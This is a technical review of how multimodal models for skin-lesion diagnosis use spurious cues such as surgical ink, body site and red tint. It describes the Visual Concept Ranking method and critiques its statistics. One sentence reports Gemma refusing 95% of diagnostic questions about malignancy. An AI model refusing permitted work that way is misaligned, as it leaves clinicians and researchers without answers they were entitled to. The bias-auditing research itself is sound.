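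None of these tests of newer models skewed the examples in the prompt, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would follow skin type as the 2024 models did.

### Sex and age

Models may also be able to infer a patient's sex or age from hair and wrinkles. In *Evaluating Sex and Age Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave 972 dermoscopic images of melanomas, nevi and benign keratoses to ChatGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.6, and asked which of the three each image showed. ChatGPT-4 was right 48% of the time and LLaVA-1.6 58%, compared with about 33% for guessing. ChatGPT-4's accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex or age.

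The paper reports one significant difference for LLaVA-1.6, which recognized 50% of nevi in women and 59% in men ($p=0.005$). That p-value looks wrong, because recalculating it from the published rates gives about 0.14. ChatGPT-4 had a gap of the same size on the same images, 43% and 52%, with a reported $p=0.141$. LLaVA-1.6 gave no usable answer for 70 of the 305 nevi, which the published test may have handled differently.

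Equal accuracy across age groups doesn't show that a model ignores age. Age is a strong clue in these images, since nevi make up 65% of the lesions in patients under 40 but only 14% in patients 60 and over. A model that used older age as evidence for melanoma should detect a larger share of the melanomas in older patients than in younger ones. ChatGPT-4 detected 79% in the youngest group and 73% in the oldest, so it shows no sign of this. LLaVA-1.6 detected 21% and 41%, which fits the pattern, but the youngest group has only 24 melanomas and the difference across age groups isn't significant. Wan and colleagues ran the experiment once, and the dataset may contain several images of the same patient, so even ChatGPT-4's more reassuring result needs repeating.

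## How to measure which visual concepts a multimodal model uses

Most of the experiments so far tested a cue that someone already suspected, such as ink or skin tone, but a large multimodal model (LMM) may also rely on cues nobody has thought to test. Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), which Janizek and colleagues introduced in February 2026, searches for such cues by testing up to 20,000 words against the model's internal activations. The main evidence that it works comes from LMMs trained on pictures of simple shapes, because the researchers could measure which cues each of those models used.

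### What saliency maps leave out

Saliency maps, such as the heat maps in the ink study, work well for a cue that occupies one spot in the picture. For example, researchers used them to show that chest X-ray classifiers responded to markers that differ between hospitals.

Other cues have no particular location. Janizek and colleagues give the example of an image's overall brightness, and a pink tint is another. Even when a map highlights the right object, it doesn't show which property of the object matters. If it highlights a mole, the model could be responding to the mole's color, border or size.

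*On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) describes two more problems with saliency maps. The structures that dermatologists look for often overlap and spread across the whole lesion, so they are harder to tell apart on a map than a car's headlights and tires. Each map also explains only one image, so an auditor who wants to know how a model treats melanomas in general has to look through many maps and guess what they have in common.

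### Correlating concepts with a model's output

Another approach is to label the images with concepts and check which concepts correlate with the model's answers or errors. MA-MONET (2024) does this for skin images. It uses MONET, a CLIP-like vision-language model (VLM) trained on 105,550 dermatology images with text from medical articles and textbooks. MONET can score any image for any concept described in words, such as "ulcer" or "purple pen".

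MA-MONET first groups test images that look alike. It then compares each group on which the classifier does worse than average with the most similar group on which the classifier does better. Concepts that are more common in the worse group may explain the errors.

The developers tried this on an image-only classifier trained on dermoscopic images from Vienna and tested on images from Barcelona. Several of the groups with many errors stood out for redness. In one of them, the classifier called 55 of 74 malignant lesions benign. Redness was associated with benign lesions in the Vienna images and with malignant ones in the Barcelona images, so a classifier that had learned the Vienna association would make this kind of error.

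Correlational methods need only the images and the model's answers, so they also work on commercial LMMs. However, a concept can correlate with the answers without affecting them. Janizek and colleagues describe a model that recognizes pneumonia from the lungs and ignores the marker in the corner of the X-ray. If an auditor's hospital mostly uses that marker on patients with pneumonia, the marker will correlate with the model's answers, and a correlational method will identify it as important even though the model doesn't rely on it.

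### Concept vectors before VCR

Researchers can test for reliance more directly if they have access to the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The researcher collects images that show a concept and others that don't, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary between the two sets.

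The next step is to calculate whether a tiny move in that direction would raise the model's score for a class, such as melanoma. This rate of change is the directional derivative, written here as $d_C(x)$ for concept $C$ and image $x$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X$, for which it is positive:

$$
\text{TCAV}_C=\frac{|\{x\in X: d_C(x)>0\}|}{|X|}
$$

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 melanomas, the score is 0.8, whether the derivatives are large or minute.

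Lucieri and colleagues applied TCAV to an image-only classifier for dermoscopic images. They tested signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks and blue-whitish veil, and concluded that the classifier used disease-related concepts correctly. But they needed expert-labeled images for every concept, and only 36 of the 200 images in one of their two datasets showed a blue-whitish veil. Researchers are unlikely to label thousands of images for "collar" or "flash reflection" just in case a model responds to one of them.

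VCR gets its labels from a vision-language model instead. An earlier method, LG-CAV, did this for ordinary image classifiers, and Janizek and colleagues adapted the idea to models that answer in text.

### The four steps of VCR

The auditor supplies $N$ unlabeled photographs and a list of $K$ concepts, each a word or phrase. Janizek and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words plus dermatology terms. They compare this approach with genetic studies that screen the whole genome without a prior hypothesis.

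**Label the photographs.** Each label is the cosine similarity between photograph $I_i$ and concept $C_k$ according to OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP:

$$
Y_{i,k}=\text{sim}(I_i,C_k)
$$

A photograph with a visible ruler should have a higher label for "ruler" than one without. The labels are continuous numbers, so researchers don't need to decide which photographs count as showing a ruler.

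**Find the concept vectors.** The LMM receives each photograph with the same prompt, including the same in-context examples if there are any. The software records the activations in one layer at the last token of the prompt. This gives a list of $D$ numbers for each photograph, and these lists form the rows of a table $A$. For each concept, ridge regression then looks for weights that predict the labels from the activations:

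$$
\hat{w}_k=\arg\min_{w}\;\|Aw-y_k\|^2+\beta\|w\|^2
$$

Here $y_k$ is the column of labels for concept $k$. The first term penalizes wrong predictions and the second penalizes large weights. Without the second term there would be no single best answer, because each photograph has thousands of activations and there are only hundreds of photographs. The solution can be written directly:

$$
\hat{w}_k=(A^\top A+\beta I)^{-1}A^\top y_k
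$$

The concept vector $v_k$ is $\hat{w}_k$ scaled to length 1. Only $y_k$ differs between concepts, so the software inverts the large matrix only once, and each extra concept adds very little computing time. A full run on 328 photographs from DDI took 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card, and testing 20,000 concepts took 8 seconds longer than testing 500.

**Measure the model's sensitivity.** The task score $S$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in "malignant", as defined earlier. Its gradient $\nabla S(a_i)$ shows how fast the score would change with each activation of photograph $i$. VCR calculates the derivative in the direction of the concept vector and averages it over all photographs:

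$$
\psi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k=\bar{g}\cdot v_k
$$

The second form follows because $v_k$ is the same for every photograph, so we can average the gradients first to get $\bar{g}$. VCR therefore ranks all 20,000 words by how closely their vectors line up with $\bar{g}$. Unlike TCAV, VCR accounts for the size of the effect, but effects in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the average for added artifacts.

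To test for significance, the auditor uses bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of photographs at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and rerunning the procedure on each set. A t-test then checks whether each concept's average $\psi_k$ across these runs differs from zero. A Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts, which gives 0.0000025 for 20,000 words. Without the correction, about 1,000 irrelevant words would pass by chance, even if the test itself were sound.

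The result is a list of words that push the answer towards or away from "malignant". Someone then has to look at the photographs with the highest and lowest labels for each word to find out what it stands for.

### Ink and an irregular border in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only two activations, one for an irregular border and one for ink, each either 1 (present) or −1 (absent). The model uses the border and ignores ink, so its gradient is $(1, 0)$ for every photograph. The auditor has ten photographs from a clinic that usually marks lesions with irregular borders:

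| Number of photographs | Irregular border | Ink |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

The correlation between ink and border is 0.6. The model's score depends only on the border, so ink's correlation with the score is also 0.6, and a correlational method would make ink look like a fairly important cue.

For VCR, suppose that the VLM labels ink perfectly, so that the labels equal the second activation. With $\beta=1$, ridge regression has to solve

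$$
\begin{pmatrix}11 & 6\\ 6 & 11\end{pmatrix}\hat{w}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\ 10\end{pmatrix}
\quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{w}\approx(0.07,\,0.87),\quad v\approx(0.08,\,1.00)
$$

The sensitivity to ink is then $1\times 0.08+0\times 1.00=0.08$. The same calculation for the border gives 1.00. VCR correctly shows that the model uses the border and hardly responds to ink. If the model also used ink, with a gradient of $(1, 0.5)$, the sensitivity to ink would be 0.58.

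VCR can separate the two cues because two of the photographs show only one of them. If five photographs showed both cues and the other five showed neither, the regression couldn't separate border from ink. Both concepts would get the vector $(0.71, 0.71)$ and a sensitivity of 0.71, so ink would appear to matter as much as the border, although the model doesn't use ink. An auditor therefore needs photographs in which the suspected cue and the real signs of cancer don't always occur together.

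A real LMM is harder to audit than this one. It has thousands of activations, so with only hundreds of photographs, the regression can fit the labels in many ways. A few exceptions may also not be enough to separate two cues.

### Testing VCR on simple shapes

Janizek and colleagues tested VCR on OpenFlamingo-4B, an LMM whose weights anyone can download. They drew pictures with one or both of two contrasting features, or neither, and trained copies of the model to call each picture "positive" or "negative". There were eight pairs of features:

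- red and green
- one object and many
- horizontal and vertical
- square and circle
- empty and filled
- striped and solid
- left and right
- top and bottom

Each training set had 400 pictures. The correlation between the first feature and the "positive" label was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the second feature had the opposite correlation. This produced models that relied on the features to different degrees. With ten resampled training sets at each correlation level, there were 400 trained models and, counting both features, 800 conditions.

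To find out which features each model used, the team gave it 200 new pictures in which every combination of the two features was equally common. They measured a feature's effect as the difference in the model's average probability of "positive" between pictures with the feature and pictures without it. This is a fair measure because the rest of each picture was random.

The correlation between VCR's scores and these measured effects was 0.53, so the scores account for about 28% of the variation in the effects ($0.53^2$). The reported p-value is very small ($4.9\times10^{-49}$), but it was calculated as if the 800 conditions were independent, when many come from the same model or from overlapping training pictures.

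The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the pairs, but for the two about position, left/right and top/bottom, VCR's scores had no significant positive correlation with the real effects. The VLM's labels may be the reason, because a picture's similarity to the word "left" may depend very little on where the object is. A model that relied on the lesion's position in the frame could therefore pass a VCR audit, and a saliency map would be better for checking this.

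For two of the six successful pairs, the words the team had planned to use were not significant. The team instead used words from the top of VCR's list, "loops" and "spots" for empty and filled, and "bars" and "cube" for striped and solid. An auditor would use VCR the same way, by reading the list and working out what the words mean. But choosing the words after seeing the results makes the agreement look better than it would have with the original words. "Loops" was also easier to interpret in pictures that contained little besides hollow ellipses than it would be in photographs of skin.

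### When the correlation reverses

In a second experiment, the team made one feature misleading. Feature A correlated perfectly with the "positive" label in both the training pictures and the probe set, the pictures used for the audit. Feature B correlated with "negative" in the training pictures but with "positive" in the probe set. A model that had learned from B should have been less likely to answer "positive" when B was present. The team excluded the two position pairs, leaving six pairs and 60 trained models.

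| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive / negative training pictures with the feature | 100% / 0% | 10% / 90% |
| Share of positive / negative probe pictures with the feature | 100% / 0% | 80% / 20% |
| Direction right, VCR | 98% | 92% |
| Direction right, correlational baseline | 100% | 18% |

The baseline correlates the OpenCLIP labels with the model's answers. It usually got B wrong because, as in the toy case, the models answered "positive" to pictures with A, and B usually appeared with A in the probe pictures.

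This is good evidence that VCR doesn't just repeat the correlations in the probe set. However, the 92% is the share of models for which VCR gave B a negative score, which the team took to be the right answer. Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that a model could instead have learned to ignore B, since A alone was enough to classify every training picture correctly. A negative score would be wrong for such a model.

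The choice of features may also have improved VCR's results. The two features in a pair are opposites, such as square and circle, and the expected answers also have opposite signs. If the vectors for "square" and "circle" pointed in opposite directions, VCR would get B right without measuring its effect. Repeating the test with unrelated features, such as a color and a shape, would show whether this matters.

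The 18% comes from a baseline that only resembles MA-MONET, so it isn't a result for MA-MONET itself, which looks for concepts associated with errors. Its developers also tested it on reversed correlations, using skin photographs and image-only classifiers. In 89% of runs, its top three suggestions included the concept they had made misleading or another that had become misleading along with it. The classifiers made many errors in those tests, but a model that relies on A in the shape pictures would make few, so MA-MONET would have few errors to analyze.

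The correlational baseline did slightly better than VCR when the probe pictures resembled the training pictures. The baseline's scores are less noisy because it doesn't estimate a concept vector from a small number of pictures. Simple correlation might therefore be enough to find the likely cues when a classifier is trained and audited at the same hospital. With an LMM, the auditor usually doesn't know what was in the training data and can't assume it resembles the clinic's photographs, which is a good reason to prefer VCR where it can be used.

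### Access, names and layers

VCR needs the model's activations and gradients, so when a company offers an LMM only as a service, as with GPT-5.2 and Gemini, its developers can use VCR but outsiders can't. Outsiders have to either audit an open model and assume that the commercial one relies on similar cues, or use methods that need only the commercial model's answers.

The names of the concepts can also mislead. A word at the top of the list means that the model responds to whatever OpenCLIP associates with that word in these photographs. For example, Janizek and colleagues found that "tattoo" stood for surgical ink. As with SemanticLens, the VLM may handle medical terms poorly. MONET's developers tested 21 skin concepts labeled by dermatologists and found an average AUC of 0.69 for the original CLIP and 0.77 for MONET. VCR works with any VLM of this type, so one could use MONET for the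 medical terms.

Some confusion between concepts would remain even with perfect labels. Ridge regression always produces a weighted sum of the photographs' activations. With 328 photographs, the 20,000 concept vectors can therefore point in at most 328 independent directions, so many of them must overlap. If the model responds to ink, "purple", "pen" and "bruise" may all rank high, and the ranking alone won't show which matters.

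*Explaining Explainability* (2024) examines this overlap, which it calls entanglement, along with two other properties of concept vectors. The vectors can be inconsistent between layers, so an audit of one layer may contradict an audit of another. They can also depend on where in the picture the concept appears. Janizek and colleagues used last-layer activations in the shape experiments and the timing tests. A concept that ranks low there might still have a clear effect in an earlier layer, so it would be worth checking whether the top concepts stay the same across several layers.

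### A slope and a real change

A directional derivative gives the effect of a very small change in the activations. Drawing ink on the skin changes the activations much more, and may change them in a direction other than the concept vector's. VCR's scores are therefore predictions about what would happen if someone edited the photograph.

Even if the direction is right, the predicted size can be wrong. Suppose the model chooses only between "malignant" and "benign", each a single token, and $P$ is the probability of "malignant". Let $z$ be the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. The task score is then $S=\log P$, and its slope is

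$$
\frac{dS}{dz}=1-P
$$

The slope is 0.9 for a lesion to which the model assigns a 10% chance of being malignant, and 0.1 for a lesion to which it assigns a 90% chance. The same cue therefore counts nine times as much for the first lesion, and lesions that the model classifies as benign dominate the average.

Suppose ink adds 3 to the log-odds. For the first lesion, the slope predicts that $S$ will rise by 2.7, but $S$ rises by only 1.9, as the probability goes from 10% to 69%. For the second, the slope predicts a rise of 0.3, but $S$ rises by only 0.1. The slope gives the right direction both times but overstates the effect, by a factor of three for the second lesion.

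Janizek and colleagues describe VCR as finding causal dependencies. That description is fair if it means changing the activations in a certain direction would change the model's answer. VCR doesn't establish that the cue in the photograph moves the activations in that direction. They recommend using VCR to generate hypotheses, which people must then interpret and test.

### Why more runs give smaller p-values

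VCR's significance test has a problem that Janizek and colleagues don't discuss but that follows from the formula for the t-test. If $\bar{\psi}$ is a concept's average sensitivity over $R$ bootstrap runs and $s$ is the standard deviation between the runs, then

$$
t=\frac{\bar{\psi}}{s/\sqrt{R}}
$$

Adding runs doesn't systematically change $\bar{\psi}$ or $s$, but it makes $\sqrt{R}$ larger, so $t$ grows and the p-value shrinks. For example, with $\bar{\psi}=0.1$ and $s=0.2$:

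| Bootstrap runs | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 7.1 | less than 0.000000001 |

The concept fails the test for 20,000 words with 25 runs and passes easily with 200, even though the auditor has no new photographs. In bootstrapping, the standard deviation between runs already estimates the result's uncertainty. An average of 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.2 is compatible with no effect, however many runs there are. The Bonferroni correction doesn't help, because it adjusts for the number of words, not the number of runs. It would be better to divide $\bar{\psi}$ by $s$ itself, or to check whether nearly all the runs give the same sign.

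The original TCAV test has a similar weakness, since *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* recommends a t-test over typically 500 training runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of an averaged TCAV score is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Averaging over more runs therefore makes the score more reproducible, but the score can still reflect an irrelevant concept.

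More photographs would add new evidence, though they might help less than expected. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), concept vectors vary less as the number of images grows, but the TCAV scores calculated from them don't necessarily become more stable. TCAV counts the signs of the derivatives, and a derivative close to zero can easily change sign. VCR may be less affected because it averages the derivatives.

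Zero may also be the wrong value to test sensitivities against, because even random vectors produced nonzero sensitivities in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021). In the paper's tests of image classifiers, the t-test used in TCAV declared meaningless concepts significant 100% of the time, compared with 0% for a permutation test. The permutation test repeatedly shuffles the concept labels among the images and calculates a new vector and sensitivity each time, to estimate what a meaningless concept would score.

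VCR could use the same test by shuffling each word's labels among the photographs. The smallest possible p-value is about one divided by the number of shuffles, so reaching the threshold for 20,000 words would take at least 400,000 shuffles per word. The LMM wouldn't have to process the photographs again, since its activations and gradients stay the same, but the test would still require 8 billion small calculations. A more practical approach is to use VCR's ranking to choose a few concepts, then edit those cues in photographs to see whether the model's answers change.

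## What multimodal models were found to use

Janizek and colleagues ran their concept ranking on DDI photographs for two small open models, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct and OpenFlamingo-4B, and then edited pictures to check three of the results. The rankings pointed to surgical ink, the face and neck, and the scalp. The edits are probably the most direct test so far of which cues in a skin picture change an LMM's answer. However, the edited pictures were computer-generated and showed skin without any lesion, so the results may not hold for clinical photographs.

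### Ink in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct

In *BiasICL*, adding examples to the prompt helped GPT-4o on dark skin and hurt it on light skin. The team wanted to explain why but couldn't rank concepts for GPT-4o, so they used OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an open model that behaved the same way. They ranked the concepts separately for light skin (FST I–II) and dark skin (FST V–VI), each with a zero-shot prompt and with in-context examples.

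The words that raised the malignancy score included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", a medical term for spots of bleeding in the skin. The photographs that best matched these words showed blue or purple marks like those dermatologists draw before a biopsy. One or both words were significant in three of the four cases, all except light skin with examples. Adding ink should therefore raise the score in those three cases and have no effect in the fourth.

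To test this, the team used Gemini 3, a Google model, to generate textbook-style close-ups of each skin type. They drew four purple dots, each with a radius of 30 pixels, at random places on each picture and compared the average score with and without the dots. The prompt with examples contained 4 malignant and 12 benign photographs from DDI, balanced between the two skin groups.

| Skin | Prompt | Ink-related word significant in the ranking | Dots raised the score |
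|---|---|---|---|
| FST I–II | Zero-shot | yes | yes |
| FST I–II | With examples | no | no |
| FST V–VI | Zero-shot | yes | yes |
| FST V–VI | With examples | yes | yes |

The prediction held in all four cases, including the one where the dots were expected to make no difference. The dots were the same dark purple in every picture, and that color stands out more on light skin than on dark skin, so poor visibility doesn't explain why the effect disappeared on light skin.

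It is less certain that the examples changed the effect on light skin. Janizek and colleagues show the sizes of the effects in charts but don't give the numbers. If, for example, the dots raised the score by 0.30 with the zero-shot prompt and by 0.15 with examples, each with a standard error of 0.10, only the first rise would be significant. But the difference between the two rises would be 0.15 with a standard error of 0.14, which could easily be chance. A test of the actual difference would show whether the examples mattered.

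### Dots that could pass for lesions

A dark purple spot on clear skin looks a little like a lesion. Some moles are blue-black, and Kaposi sarcoma, which appears in DDI, often causes purple spots. The prompt ends with "this lesion is", and the dots are the only things in the picture those words could refer to. The higher score might therefore mean the model responds to dark spots in general, as a dermatologist would, and not to ink.

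Testing brown dots of the same size and darkness would help distinguish the two explanations. If they raised the score as much as purple ones, the test would provide little evidence about ink. A better test would be to draw a pen line around a real lesion, as Winkler and colleagues did with a gentian violet pen.

The size of the dots relative to the picture also matters. Four dots of this radius would cover about 1% of a picture 1,024 pixels wide and high, but more than a fifth of one that is 224 by 224 pixels, the size the model received. If the dots covered that much of the picture, a response to them would be much weaker evidence about a clinic's pen marks.

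The score is also a problem because the team measured the log-probability of "malignant" alone, which a cue can change without making "malignant" more or less likely relative to "benign". In a hypothetical example, the model gives "malignant" a probability of 0.20 and "benign" 0.30 for plain skin, and spreads the rest over other words. For a face, it gives them 0.10 and 0.15, because a phrase like "on the cheek" is now a more likely ending. The log-probability of "malignant" falls by 0.69, but its share of the two answers' combined probability stays at 40%.

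In their experiments with simple shapes, Janizek and colleagues avoided this by dividing the probability of "positive" by the combined probability of "positive" and "negative". They could do the same for the skin pictures without new runs, provided they also saved the score for "benign".

### Ink as an explanation for the skin tone pattern

Janizek and colleagues suggest that examples may change a model's reliance on ink differently for each skin group, perhaps because the example photographs show ink in different proportions. This could explain only part of the pattern they set out to study. On dark skin, the dots raised the score with both prompts, so the model can't have improved there by switching from ignoring ink to using it.

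The explanation is more plausible for light skin. If inked lesions in the light-skin photographs are more often malignant, a model that stops using ink will lose some accuracy on those photographs. Counting the inked photographs in DDI by diagnosis and skin type would test this. The explanation would fail if ink were equally common in malignant and benign lesions on light skin.

The mix of examples could produce the effect by accident. If the 16 examples were balanced within each diagnosis, each skin group had 2 malignant and 6 benign ones. Suppose that 30% of all photographs show ink, whatever the diagnosis. The chance that ink then appears on at least one of the benign examples and on neither of the malignant ones is

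$$
0.7^2\times(1-0.7^6)\approx 0.43
$$

The chance that ink appears only on malignant examples is about 0.06. In a prompt with three times as many benign examples, the inked lesions will therefore often all be benign, which could cancel out an earlier link between ink and cancer. This could happen by chance in one skin group and not the other. Repeating the dot test with many different draws of examples would show how often it does.

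### Faces, necks and scalps in OpenFlamingo-4B

When the prompt contained examples, the words that lowered OpenFlamingo-4B's malignancy score included "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair". The photographs that matched "collar", "neck" and "teeth" mostly showed faces and necks, while those that matched "hair" showed scalps more than hair in general. The model also gave significantly lower scores to generated pictures of faces and necks, and to pictures of scalps, than to generated pictures of plain skin. These tests used only light skin, so the results don't show whether the effect differs by skin tone.

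In their discussion, Janizek and colleagues write that lesions on a face or scalp received lower malignancy predictions than identical lesions on generic skin. However, they state in the appendix that the generated skin pictures contain no lesions, and that they pasted patches of this skin onto faces and scalps. The experiment therefore shows that the background changes the score when no lesion is present, but not that a melanoma on the cheek would get a lower score than the same melanoma on the arm.

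The effect might well carry over to pictures with a lesion if the model effectively adds up evidence from the lesion and the background. But the background could also matter less when there is a lesion to respond to. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, an open medical LMM from Google, for a diagnosis. It still gave one in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma. A score for a picture without a lesion may mostly reflect a default answer like this, with the background raising or lowering the score.

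The pictures that show a face or neck also look as if they were taken from further away than the plain ones, and distance alone can affect a classifier. In the MIDAS photographs, DeepDerm detected fewer malignant lesions at 30 cm than at 15 cm. Pasting the same patches onto an arm or a back, photographed from the same distance as the face, would separate the effect of body part from that of distance.

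The effect could also come from the examples in the prompt rather than from the model's training. If the lesions on faces among the 16 examples happened to be benign, the model could have copied that pattern. Running the face test with a zero-shot prompt would show whether it did.

### Whether a lower score on the face makes sense

Basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas grow mostly on skin with years of sun exposure, such as the face, neck and bald scalp. Many melanomas grow on the trunk and legs, but the carcinomas are far more common. A rule that lowers the malignancy score for every lesion on the face therefore seems to adjust it in the wrong direction for most skin cancers.

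The number of cancers on the face isn't quite the right measure, though, because harmless spots are common there too. What matters is $\lambda$, the share of malignant lesions that are on the face divided by the same share for benign ones. Suppose a clinic finds half of its malignant lesions and a quarter of its benign ones on the face and neck, so that $\lambda$ is 2, and a quarter of all its lesions are malignant. The chance of cancer for a lesion on the face or neck is then

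$$
\frac{0.5\times 0.25}{0.5\times 0.25+0.25\times 0.75}=0.40
$$

A model that used body site correctly at this clinic would raise its score for lesions on the face, from 25% to 40% on average. OpenFlamingo-4B lowers it, which would be correct only where $\lambda$ is below 1, as it could be at a children's clinic or in an app whose users mostly photograph acne.

Nobody has traced where the effect comes from. Web captions are one possible source, as they are for the effect of rulers, since few captions on pictures of faces mention cancer.

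### Ten copies of every picture

Janizek and colleagues made ten altered copies of each generated picture by rotating it up to 15 degrees, shifting it and cropping it slightly. They did this partly to increase statistical power. Copies can reduce the noise from framing, but ten versions of one face are not ten faces. If $m$ is the number of copies and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of copies of the same picture, the variance of the average is larger than an ordinary test assumes by a factor of

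$$
1+(m-1)\rho
$$

With ten copies of each picture and a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 9.1, so 100 copies contain about as much information as 11 separate pictures. A t-test that treats all the copies as independent will give a $t$ value about three times too large. Correcting for this would reduce a result of $t=3.0$ (p = 0.003) to about $t=1.0$ (p ≈ 0.33).

The reported significance could be badly overstated if it counts every copy of a picture as a separate case. This matters most for the face and scalp tests, which compare different sets of pictures. Averaging the ten scores for each picture before running the significance test would fix the problem.

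The dot test is less affected by differences between pictures because they cancel out when it compares each picture with and without dots. An analysis that ignored this pairing would overstate the uncertainty, while counting the copies as separate pictures would understate it. The two mistakes partly offset each other. The number of distinct pictures still limits how far the result generalizes, since all of them came from one image generator and two similar prompts.

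### From a changed score to a changed verdict

A cue can have a highly significant effect on the score without changing any verdict. The score is a logarithm, so a rise of 0.5 multiplies the probability of "malignant" by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The table shows which lesions would get a different verdict if "malignant" were a single token, "benign" were the only alternative, and every lesion's score moved by the same amount.

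| Change in the score | A rise turns "benign" into "malignant" if the original probability was | A drop turns "malignant" into "benign" if it was |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45–50% | 50–55% |
| 0.5 | 30–50% | 50–82% |
| 1.0 | 18–50% | 50–100% |

The last column overstates the effect of a drop because real changes are smaller for lesions that already have a high probability, as the earlier calculation for the ranking method showed. The number of verdicts that change also depends on how many lesions lie within these ranges. Finding this out for OpenFlamingo would require scoring photographs of real lesions.

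Some LMMs give most lesions the same answer. In *Skin-R1* (2025), MedGemma-4B classified 7,860 of 8,390 lesions as "precancerous in situ". LLaVA-Med-7B, another medical LMM, classified 5,563 of the same 8,390 as benign. If most of a model's scores are far from the point where the answer changes, adding ink will rarely change the answer, even if it shifts the score every time.

The order of the answer options can affect a model's answer more than anything in the picture. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) reports a test in which LLaVA chose between "benign" and "malignant" for skin images. Its F1 score was 66 when "benign" was option A and "malignant" was option B. When the options were swapped, the score fell to 4, while accuracy stayed close to 50%. These results are consistent with the model picking option B nearly every time. A test for the effect of ink that used only this model's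 written answers would find none with either order.

In the same experiments, Gemma, a general-purpose Google model, refused to answer 95% of the time when asked whether malignant skin cancer was present. Asking it to choose between two options removed the refusals. Anyone testing a cue therefore needs a prompt that produces usable answers, and should repeat the test with another wording before attributing the result to the model.

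### A red tint in a CLIP-based classifier

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) tested a cue in WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, on dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019. They trained a simple linear classifier on the image encoder's output vectors to separate 3,629 melanomas from 4,000 other lesions.

To find out what the classifier used, they first trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites each vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few components from a large set:

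$$
\mathbf{x}\approx \mathbf{b}+\sum_j a_j\mathbf{v}_j
$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the direction of component $j$, $a_j$ is how strongly it is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. At most 64 of the 30,000 components could be active for any image. The team estimated each component's contribution to the classifier's output $y$ by multiplying its activity by the slope of the output, $a_j\,\partial y/\partial a_j$. Unlike Visual Concept Ranking, which also uses slopes but starts from a list of words, a sparse autoencoder can find a cue that nobody has named because it starts from the model's own vectors.

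Two of the most influential components responded to a red or pink background, and they accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output. Dreyer and colleagues then doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum, and ran the classifier on the altered test images.

| Test images | Melanomas classified correctly | Other lesions classified correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
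| Original | 80.5% | 68.1% | 74.3% |
| More red | 59.9% | 82.8% | 71.4% |

When images had a red tint, the classifier missed about 21 more melanomas in every 100 and raised about 15 fewer false alarms in every 100 other lesions. Its average accuracy across the two groups barely changed, so most of the effect comes from the classifier treating red as a sign that a lesion is not a melanoma. As with rulers and ink, changing the threshold would work well only if every image had the same tint.

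This edit can redden the lesion more than the skin around it, because light skin already has a high red value that soon reaches the maximum. For example, a skin pixel with red at 0.85 goes to 1.0, while a brown lesion pixel with red at 0.40 goes to 0.80 and turns bright red. Melanomas are often dark brown, and a bright red one looks less typical. Part of the drop in melanoma accuracy may therefore come from the lesion's new color rather than the background. Tinting only the skin outside the lesion would separate the two effects.

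A second experiment supports the team's view that the red components matter. They trained another linear classifier on vectors they had shifted at random along the direction for red. The same tint lowered this classifier's melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the first. A single direction in the encoder's output therefore seems to account for much of the effect. But the team found this direction by comparing images with more and less red, so it could also include the color of the lesion.

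The association between redness and malignancy may come from how hospitals took their pictures. The MA-MONET audit found opposite associations in images from Vienna and Barcelona. ISIC 2019 includes images from both cities, so the direction of the association in the combined collection depends on how many images come from each.

### How an image encoder could pass a cue to an LMM

The red-tint classifier is not an LMM, but many LMMs, including OpenFlamingo, receive their pictures through an encoder of the same type. An LMM can use ink only if two things are true. The encoder has to produce a different vector when ink is present, and the language model has to change its answer in response to that difference. If ink moves the encoder's output by an amount $c$ in direction $\mathbf{u}$, and $\mathbf{g}$ is the slope of the log-odds of "malignant" with respect to that output, then the log-odds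 change by roughly

$$
\Delta z\approx c\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{u})
$$

If either $c$ or $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is zero, ink has no effect on the answer.

Encoders like CLIP almost certainly represent ink. The "tattoo" labels in the ranking came from OpenCLIP and led Janizek and colleagues to photographs with pen marks. Whether the language model uses this information depends on its training and on the prompt. OpenFlamingo's encoder processes each picture separately, so its output for the test picture is the same whatever examples come before it. If the examples did remove the effect of ink on light skin, they must have done so later, where the model combines pictures and words.

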